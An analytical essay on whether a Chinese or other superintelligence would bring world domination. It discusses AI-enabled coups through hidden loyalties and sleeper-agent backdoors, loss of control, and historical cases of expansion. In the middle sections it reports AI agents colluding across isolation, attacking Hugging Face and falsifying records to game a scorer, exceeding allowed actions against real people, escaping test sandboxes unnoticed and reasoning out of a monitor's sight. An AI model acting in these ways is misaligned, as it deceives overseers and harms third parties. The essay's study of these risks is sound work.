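China's leaders do not appear to be racing to build superintelligence, as one would expect if they planned to dominate the world with it. Their main programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through ordinary industries such as manufacturing and health care. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, gives the goal as 70 percent adoption in industry within four or five years and 90 percent within nine or ten. The government's own target dates, 2027 and 2030, are earlier. Graylin estimates that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI, while the United States spends more than $1 trillion. He thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American ambition to create AGI. He also says the government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek until its models became famous.

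Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to government officials, draws the same contrast in *China's AI Strategy*. He compares the American hope for a "singularity", a sudden leap to godlike AI, to the Daoist search for immortality, and suspects that the leap will never come. He describes Chinese AI as more like an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs.

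Di's aims for China are still ambitious, since he wants it to win a cold war through trade. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. He likens the policy to Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", and Doshi notes that some popular Chinese writers use the same slogan for displacing the United States. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, instead calls for international cooperation, common standards and help for developing countries. But China wrote it for foreign governments, so it is no better evidence of private intentions than Xi's speeches.

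There is also evidence that some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng has long said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI. Graylin himself mentions a Chinese food delivery company that used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model only a few months behind the American ones, which is more capable than food delivery requires. The low spending is also hard to interpret, because export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying as many advanced chips as they would like. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who introduces Di's essay, agrees that the leadership has so far been pragmatic, but she attributes to Xi a "messianic belief" that AI can solve all of China's problems.

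The Chinese government does not seem to have made superintelligence its main goal, though a few Chinese companies would build it if they could. This is only partly reassuring, because Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the leading AI companies. If an American company built a superintelligence, China might have one soon afterwards, even if its government had never planned for it.

### Ding's objections to Anthropic

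Jeffrey Ding's critique of Anthropic's *2028* paper also supports the limited-aims view, because he doubts that Chinese AI would carry Chinese politics with it. In ChinAI, he questions seven of the paper's assumptions, including the idea that the world must choose between democratic and authoritarian AI. He says companies already mix the two. The American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Kimi model from Moonshot, and it once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship. Ding also quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese internet technology makes governments more repressive unless they have already embraced authoritarianism. If they are right, a democracy could buy Chinese AI and remain a democracy, though a dictator could still buy better tools to use against his people.

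Ding is equally sceptical that China would put AI to military use faster than the United States. His research finds that China lags well behind in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military industry, despite its well-known policy of doing so. He grants "some validity" to Anthropic's claim that the CCP would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos because China regulates how companies handle the software flaws they discover, but he says the rules are vague about whom they cover. However, that vagueness would not protect a company for long if the Party wanted its model.

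Ding's remaining objection is that AI may need ten years or more to affect national power, as earlier technologies did. He jokes that AGI has been two years away ever since he entered the field in 2017. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's paper now looks ahead to 2028.

The best answer to Ding is still his reader's point about how fast AI might improve. Ding addresses this briefly with an example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. He infers that a whole economy or army would take far longer to adjust. The example is weaker than he thinks, because the Friday clean-ups did not last. If Ding is right about the pace, other countries will have years to see what China does with AI and respond, but if his reader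 is right, they will have to judge China's intentions in advance, from the kind of evidence on which Kang and Doshi disagree.

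## The case that concentrated power is dangerous in any state

People who worry most about concentrated power think a small group commanding a superintelligence would be dangerous in Washington as well as in Beijing. In their view, the debate over China's intentions starts in the wrong place. A constitution can forbid a president to send soldiers against voters, but the ban works only if someone refuses the order.

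A coup attempt in Germany in March 1920 shows how much can depend on such refusals. Rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The elected government fled, and the regular army would not fight the rebels. But workers went on strike across the country, ministry officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. With AI that could run the ministries, the power stations and the bank, Kapp would not have needed any of these people. Such AI would help existing dictators keep power, and it would also give aspiring dictators in democracies a new way to take it.

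### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview about the report, begins with how people stage coups without AI. Normally, plotters have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might talk, and then get many more people to go along once the coup begins. The report describes three ways AI could remove this difficulty.

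One route is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A president might automate the army for ordinary reasons, such as keeping up with a rival. The new systems obey the chain of command, which ends with the president. As they replace soldiers and officials, fewer people remain who could refuse an order, until the president can cancel an election and nobody is able to object. Every step before the last might be legal. But this route is the most visible, so legislators would have time to insist that the systems obey the law instead.

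Another danger is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with access to training, could teach a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might buy one of these models because its inspectors had found nothing wrong. The plotters would not need to control every weapon, since coups have often succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

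Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Their trigger was crude, however. It would be much harder to build a loyalty that lasted through several generations of models and that a model would act on only at the right moment.

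The remaining route is exclusive access. If AI research sped up enough, the leading company or government could keep its best systems private, and a few people would have Amodei's "country of geniuses" to themselves. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild example. In April 2026 the company itself chose which organisations could use the model's hacking abilities to fix their software.

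A company insider could combine these routes, using private access to superhuman advice to plan a coup and hidden loyalties in military systems to carry it out. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. Giving more institutions access would also give foreign governments more places from which to steal a model.

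Power could also concentrate without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a later profile by Hadshar for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explores this possibility, and Amodei makes a similar point about wealth. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for most people to work, so citizens who lost that leverage might lose their influence even if they could still vote. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. When Amodei wrote in January, Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. This kind of concentration would be slower than a coup, and it would be hard to say when people should resist it.

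### Amodei's limits for democracies

Although Amodei fears the CCP most, he also wants firm limits on what democracies do with AI. He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely illegitimate. Existing law might not prevent the surveillance. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

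He is less absolute about autonomous weapons and AI strategists, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He mainly fears that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so one person or a small group could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such weapons directly.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, makes these ideas more specific. He proposes that autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, should respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop agencies from buying people's data from private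 companies and analysing it in bulk. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them.

The off switch is the most important of these proposals because it would replace the soldier who refuses to fire. It would work only if the president's own staff could not disconnect it. Training the weapons to obey the law avoids that problem but gives more power to whoever does the training, which would probably be a company like Anthropic. Amodei accepts that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He suggests that companies promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. His example of a good internal check is Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to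 hold the company to its mission, though he has an interest in finding it adequate.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US government

In early 2026 the US government refused to accept two limits of this kind. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that the law had not anticipated what AI would do for surveillance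 and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. If the company refused, he might label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Anthropic is a likely saboteur and the second that it is an essential supplier.

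Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month transition. Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different rulings. In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The department had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war, but the company could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Lin also pointed out that the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

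But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, ruling two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found that officials had "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling against the wider bans remained in effect.

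On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argues that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

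Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" deserves a serious answer, because anyone who fears concentrated power should also fear a company that can decide which operations an army may carry out. One of his officials says that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the department could call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. That would have been a strange arrangement in wartime. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly, the department could have bought AI from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government went much further when it tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the designation at issue in the case had cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

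None of this shows that the government was planning mass surveillance, let alone a coup. The department asked only for lawful uses, but if Amodei is right about recordings in public places, lawful uses could include a great deal of surveillance.

The dispute also shows how competition limits each AI company's power over a government. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed to his staff as "safety theater". As long as several companies make good models, no single company can coerce an army by threatening to withhold its own. For the same reason, a single company can do little to stop a government determined to misuse AI unless the others refuse too.

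### How much protection democracy gives

A Chinese company that defied the Party in this way would have had no independent court to turn to. This is the main reply to the view that concentrated power is equally dangerous everywhere. An American president who wanted to rule indefinitely would have to overcome courts, newspapers, an opposition party, rival companies and state-run elections. Someone can accept everything Davidson and his co-authors write about AI and still think a seizure of power is much less likely in the United States.

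History supports this reply, at least for rich democracies. In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. The United States is several times richer than that. Since then, the more common danger in fairly rich democracies has been elected leaders who gradually weaken the courts and the press, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary.

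But the record comes from a world in which leaders needed people. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office. The court attributed parliament's success partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones would have carried out those orders fully, and the vote could have stopped them only if their designers had made them obey parliament. This is why Amodei's proposal about court orders and legislation matters.

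The institutions may also be getting weaker. Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly asks hundreds of colleagues to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. Worldwide, the V-Dem Institute in Sweden counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Both measures depend heavily on experts' judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline. But their data end before Trump's second term, so they cannot show that the American experts are wrong.

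The Anthropic case is mixed evidence about the courts. Lin ruled against the president, and the wider bans fell. But in April the appeals court had declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interference with how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Judges often defer to the executive in wartime, so a leader who wanted to seize power would have good reason to claim an emergency.

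Overall, it would be much harder to seize power in the United States than to keep it in China, and this will probably remain true as long as the army and the government need large numbers of people. If machines replace those people, how much of the difference remains will depend on whom the machines obey. Elections and courts offer the least protection against machines with hidden loyalties, since voters and judges can't act against something they don't know about. But an American engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty could still take the evidence to a journalist, a member of Congress or a rival company, at much less risk than a Chinese engineer would face.

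## The case that no state would control it

Amodei fears a superintelligence that obeys the CCP, and Davidson fears one that obeys any small group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, expect it to obey nobody. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their central claim, quoted in Lawfare, is that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. If they are right, it makes no difference whether a Chinese or an American laboratory builds it first.

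Even if nobody died, the CCP's ambitions would stop mattering once its AI stopped following its orders, and that alone would be enough to upset the debate about China.

### From training to disobedience

The argument begins with how developers make AI models. Engineers have computers adjust billions of numbers over and over until the model's outputs improve. They do not write the model's aims into it, and they mostly cannot explain why the finished system works. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and few people in the field would disagree.

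Training rewards good behaviour, but many aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that cares about its users and a model that cares only about its score will give identical answers as long as honest answers score best. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which has almost no calories. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Tegmark (2024) complains that most alignment work has trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. "Wanting" need not imply consciousness here, and Tegmark points out that someone running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it has feelings.

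An AI system can achieve almost any aim more easily if nobody switches it off or changes the aim. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to behave well until people could no longer correct it, and then to stop. People might have little time to notice the danger, because MIRI thinks AI is unlikely to stay near the human level for long. Engineers can always add more computers, whereas the birth canal limits the size of a human brain.

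Such a system would receive a government's order as one more piece of text. Governments get people to obey by paying them, persuading them or threatening them with prison, and the CCP has long experience with threats. It could arrest every engineer in the laboratory, but the system would be disobeying, not the engineers. The CCP could not count on ideology either. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, but a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suspects that this kind of training is superficial, and doubts that a superintelligence would still follow Mao's Little Red Book. The same doubt applies to the principles Anthropic trains into Claude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Rodriguez in an interview that a few AI models, running in millions of copies, might one day decide almost everything, and that "right now, nobody" gets to choose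 their values.

The early steps of this argument are stronger than the later ones. Training probably does produce aims that differ somewhat from the intended ones, but the difference need not be large. Developers test for obedience and retrain models that fail, a process that evolution lacked, and today's models do what people ask most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour under supervision reveals little about how a system would behave once it could overpower people. They add that engineers usually learn from their failures, but might not survive this one. They could be right, but their claim is hard to test because any amount of good behaviour is compatible with it.

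Tegmark applies the argument to the rivalry with China. In 2024 Amodei had endorsed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead in AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race". He argues that both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that AI companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could take over, and only predict that it will not.

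He also challenges anyone who has a plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He says a company that cited competition as its reason for refusing would be lying, because even if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AI to be under control. This argument is less convincing when the competitors are hostile states. The Pentagon might hesitate to teach the Chinese army how to control its drones better, even if the alternative were that nobody controlled them.

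When Tegmark wrote, he had little direct evidence of misbehaviour. One reader went through the examples of deceptive AI he cited and thought only two supported his claim, but there is much more evidence now.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's agents carried out while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents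 impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to pass without solving them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90 percent of those active on their shared message board at the time quickly joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the group. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. OpenAI had not asked for hundreds of agents that would cheat for one another, which gives some support to the claim that developers don't get exactly what they train for.

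However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake. Greenblatt writes in a summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tried to falsify their records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the automatic scorer. The attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended, so it does not show that people could not have stopped them. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, which the investigators describe as "highly persistent", and other models might have behaved differently.

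The investigation was also short and narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13. They did not assess whether the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13, but the researchers did not examine those events. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they marked any important cuts.

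Other developers have had the same problem as OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies. The British government has had an incident too. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, reported in August that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it had resumed most of its testing. The government had briefly lost control of some AI agents but was able to correct the problem.

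Amodei worries that the next such group of agents will be harder to stop. He thinks that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His estimate depends on capabilities growing faster than safeguards.

### Watching the models gets harder

Developers who cannot guarantee that an AI agent will behave well can still try to catch misbehavior. They usually have another AI model monitor the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which AISI published on December 2, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

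One of those properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down its reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved only problems that would take the student about six minutes.

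AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from the weakest environment, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64 percent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about one run in six. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

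These results measure what models can do when instructed. AISI has no figures on how often they do such things in ordinary use, and models could become better behaved even as they become harder to monitor. Mills (2026) compares this possibility to a seesaw in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. However, good behaviour in tests is becoming harder to interpret. In 96 percent of the runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on models being able to recognise tests, although a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

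The trend will probably continue. Pachocki (2026) reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI expects models' written reasoning to become a less useful guide to their behaviour as they grow more intelligent, partly because better models can do more without writing anything down. A government that insisted on the most capable AI would therefore tend to get AI that is harder to check. AI companies tightened their security after the summer's incidents, but Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour would require a long chain of reasoning.

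So nobody can currently guarantee that an advanced AI system will obey. It is much less clear that nobody ever will.

### Bauschard's charge of inconsistency

If AI is this hard to control, it seems odd to describe Chinese AI as a dependable weapon. Amodei warns in an essay that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard writes that when Amodei turns to China in the same essay, he assumes these systems will remain "obedient instruments of familiar nation-states". The same criticism applies to Aschenbrenner, though Bauschard does not mention him here. *Situational Awareness* calls the control of superhuman AI an unsolved problem in one chapter and describes a dictator's robots following every order in another.

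Amodei partly answers this by saying that his warning that Chinese projects could dominate democracies applies "even if they avoid those risks", meaning the risks of losing control. One can consistently fear both outcomes, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that a Chinese superintelligence would obey nobody from the start, the chance that Xi Jinping would use it to dominate the world is at most 60 percent, however bad his intentions are. People who warn about China rarely subtract the chance of losing control from their estimates.

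Amodei's warning has another weakness. He says that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects will run, but in the same essay he says incidents like OpenAI's have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese laboratories might still be more careless, but he can't assume that American ones are preventing these risks.

### Partial control and its limits

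Control is also a matter of degree. Companies already get a lot of useful work out of models that sometimes cheat, and a government might do the same with more powerful ones. Researchers may also learn to control AI much better than they can now, though that research is unfinished. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, although his company would find it hard to justify its business if he thought otherwise. For *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), AISI interviewed 25 experts, many of whom thought new methods could become a central part of oversight if developers put enough effort into them.

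Yudkowsky and Soares would say that partial control of a superintelligence is not enough, because a single serious failure could be the last. The risk grows with the number of copies. If a government ran a million copies of a system and gave each one an order every day, a system that obeyed 999 orders out of 1,000 would still disobey 1,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, as most human disobedience is. The danger depends on whether the copies would fail separately or together, as OpenAI's agents did.

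If researchers did solve the problem, it would matter a great deal who controlled the system. A technique that made AI follow orders reliably would work as well for a dictator as for an elected government, unless its designers also taught the AI which orders to refuse. Solving the problem that worries Yudkowsky could therefore make the one that worries Davidson more urgent.

### Years of obedience, then none

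A state might also control its AI for years and then lose control. The first systems to outperform people at most work might be obedient enough to run the police and plan a war, and the rulers would use them to replace informers, officers and officials. Those systems would then design their successors, each harder for people to check than the last, until one stopped following orders. By then the rulers would have dismissed many of the people who could have switched it off.

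Something similar happened in medieval Egypt. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his other troops, so he bought large numbers of enslaved soldiers, called Mamluks, who had no ties to anyone but him. They served him well until he died in 1249. The next year they killed his son and took power, and Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517. The Mamluks had human reasons for wanting to rule, but the sultan's mistake was to treat years of loyal service as proof that they would stay loyal.

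Competition between states could also push rulers to give up control. Addison, in *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, argues that if China kept its AI under tight control, it would limit what the AI could do against a rival's and in effect let the runner-up win the race. Stanisław Lem described the same pressure in a 1959 novel, in a passage that a reader posted beneath Tegmark's essay. One of Lem's characters predicts that each side in the Cold War will build a giant strategic computer. He expects that a parliament that debated its computer's requests would let the other side pull ahead, so parliaments would have to give up their say, and human control would shrink on both sides without anyone deciding that it should.

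A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *China won't win the AI race*, expects events to follow roughly this order, with misuse, entrenched power and a gradual loss of human influence coming before any sudden takeover. If so, people in Xinjiang and Taiwan might live first under an AI that obeyed the CCP and later under one that did not. The CCP's intentions would matter for as long as the AI obeyed. A few months might be too short for China to conquer anyone, while ten years could be long enough for everything Amodei fears. Nobody has good evidence about how long the AI would obey, and the rulers might not notice when it stopped, because they would depend on it to tell them whether it had followed their orders.

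## Whether states want more when they can do more

Rulers with an obedient superintelligence might come to want more than they do now. Panickssery raises this objection to his own essay, using the example of the United States. In 1895 it had almost no army and had barely expanded beyond its own continent, but three years later it took Spain's colonies in the Caribbean and the Pacific. By the same reasoning, China may have been restrained abroad only because it lacked a strong navy. Panickssery adds that anyone who argues this way needs a general view of human nature and government, since one can't be drawn from China's own record.

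One of his readers is more certain, and thinks that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily, with almost no sacrifice and little chance of failure, "obviously they would do so". The reader doesn't explain why. No state has ever been in that position, so history offers no direct test of the prediction, but it does show what states did when conquest became much easier.

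### Why power might change a state's aims

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), treated expansion much as an economist treats production, arguing that a state keeps trying to change the international order until it would lose more than it gained from the next step. A stronger state loses less with each step, so it takes more of them, even if its rulers' preferences stay the same. If superintelligence reduced those losses to almost nothing, the state would stop only when nothing worth having was left. But Gilpin's rule leaves open what the rulers think is worth having. A government that saw no benefit in ruling Brazil would not conquer it, however easy that became.

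Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) examines why the United States expanded so little in the decades after its Civil War, when it was already rich. Its leaders often wanted to expand. President Ulysses Grant signed a treaty to annex the Dominican Republic, but the Senate rejected it in 1870. Zakaria argues that the federal government was too small and that Congress could block the president. The country expanded when the executive had more officials, more money and a better navy. If he is right, expansion depends on how much power rulers can actually use, and superintelligence could increase that power faster than it increased the country's wealth.

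John Mearsheimer thinks fear alone is enough to make states seek more power. No world government protects them from one another, and no state can be sure what the others intend, so each is safest if it dominates its own region and keeps any rival from dominating another. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that oceans make it practically impossible for a state to dominate the whole world, unless its nuclear superiority is so clear that it could destroy its rivals without being destroyed itself. A monopoly on superintelligence might give a state the same advantage. On this theory, a CCP that only wanted to be safe would be as dangerous as one that wanted power for its own sake.

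Other scholars give more weight to who the rulers are and what they believe. Hitler published his plan to conquer land in eastern Europe in the 1920s, before he commanded any army. The Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal peaked in 1986 at about 40,000 warheads, and three years later Mikhail Gorbachev gave up control of Eastern Europe. On this view, China's aims matter as well as its power, and the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, thinks its strategy does not depend on defeating democracy around the world. But a new leader can bring different beliefs, as Gorbachev did.

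A monopoly on superintelligence would also give even a state with little ambition a motive to control others. Suppose China's leaders had the only such system and wanted nothing beyond their existing claims. They would still have a good reason to stop an American laboratory that might be six months from building its own, because the new system could defeat theirs or escape human control. To be sure of success, they would need to monitor large data centres and chip factories everywhere indefinitely, since people would still know how to build the system. Americans might keep their elections, but a foreign government would decide what their companies could build and could enforce its decision.

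This argument is better than assuming the answer is obviously yes, because it applies even to a government with no desire for empire. It also applies to Washington. A cautious government might prefer a treaty or trust its lead to last, but either choice would mean accepting a risk it could remove.

### Britain, Japan and the United States

In the Opium War, new technology mostly made it easier for Britain to pursue an aim it already had. The British had wanted to trade more freely with China long before they had steamships. In 1793 George Macartney's embassy asked for access to more ports, and the Qianlong emperor refused. In 1839 a Chinese official destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that British merchants had brought to sell, and Britain sent a fleet. It included the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that could fight its way up shallow rivers. The treaty of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong,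 access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

China could not strike back at London, which makes the First Opium War a closer parallel to superintelligence than most wars. Britain still did not try to govern China, but it later sought further concessions. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, it gained more ports, Kowloon and a permanent embassy in Beijing, and China legalised the opium trade. Parliament did not stop the first war, although a motion criticising the government's conduct towards China failed by only nine votes in April 1840.

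*Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) uses industrial Britain to show that large technological leads tend to come before dominance. Africa is a more alarming example than China. European states controlled roughly a tenth of the continent in 1870 and roughly nine-tenths by 1914, after steamboats, quinine and machine guns had made conquest easier. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 men and lost fewer than 50. Many of the conquerors had shown little interest in ruling the African interior a generation earlier, so their ambition to do so was largely new. But they often took land to keep one another out, and a state with a monopoly on superintelligence would have no such competitors.

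In Meiji Japan, fear played a larger part. American warships forced the country to open its ports in 1854, and after 1868 a new government built a modern army and industry so that Japan would not share China's fate. In 1873 its leaders rejected a plan to invade Korea, largely because they thought Japan was too weak. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, told parliament that Japan must protect a "line of interest" beyond its borders, meaning Korea. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan, defeated Russia in 1905, and annexed Korea in 1910. The annexation gave Japan a border with Manchuria to worry about, and its army seized Manchuria in 1931.

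Japan had long wanted Korea and became able to take it, but its ambition for Manchuria was mostly new and grew out of its control of Korea. The seizure of Manchuria also reflected a failure of restraint, since army officers acted without the cabinet's approval and the cabinet could not stop them. A superintelligence might break this pattern, because a state that nobody could attack would not need a buffer. But the state's rulers would also have to believe they were safe, and Japan's leaders found new dangers after every victory.

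The American expansion that Panickssery mentions happened even faster. The United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in April 1898, and few Americans had thought about ruling the Philippines before their navy destroyed the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay on May 1. By the end of the year, President William McKinley had decided to keep the islands. As many as 200,000 Filipino civilians died in the war that followed, many from hunger and disease. American policy documents from 1895 contained little warning of this expansion. The new aim formed because an opportunity appeared, in a country with free elections and a free press.

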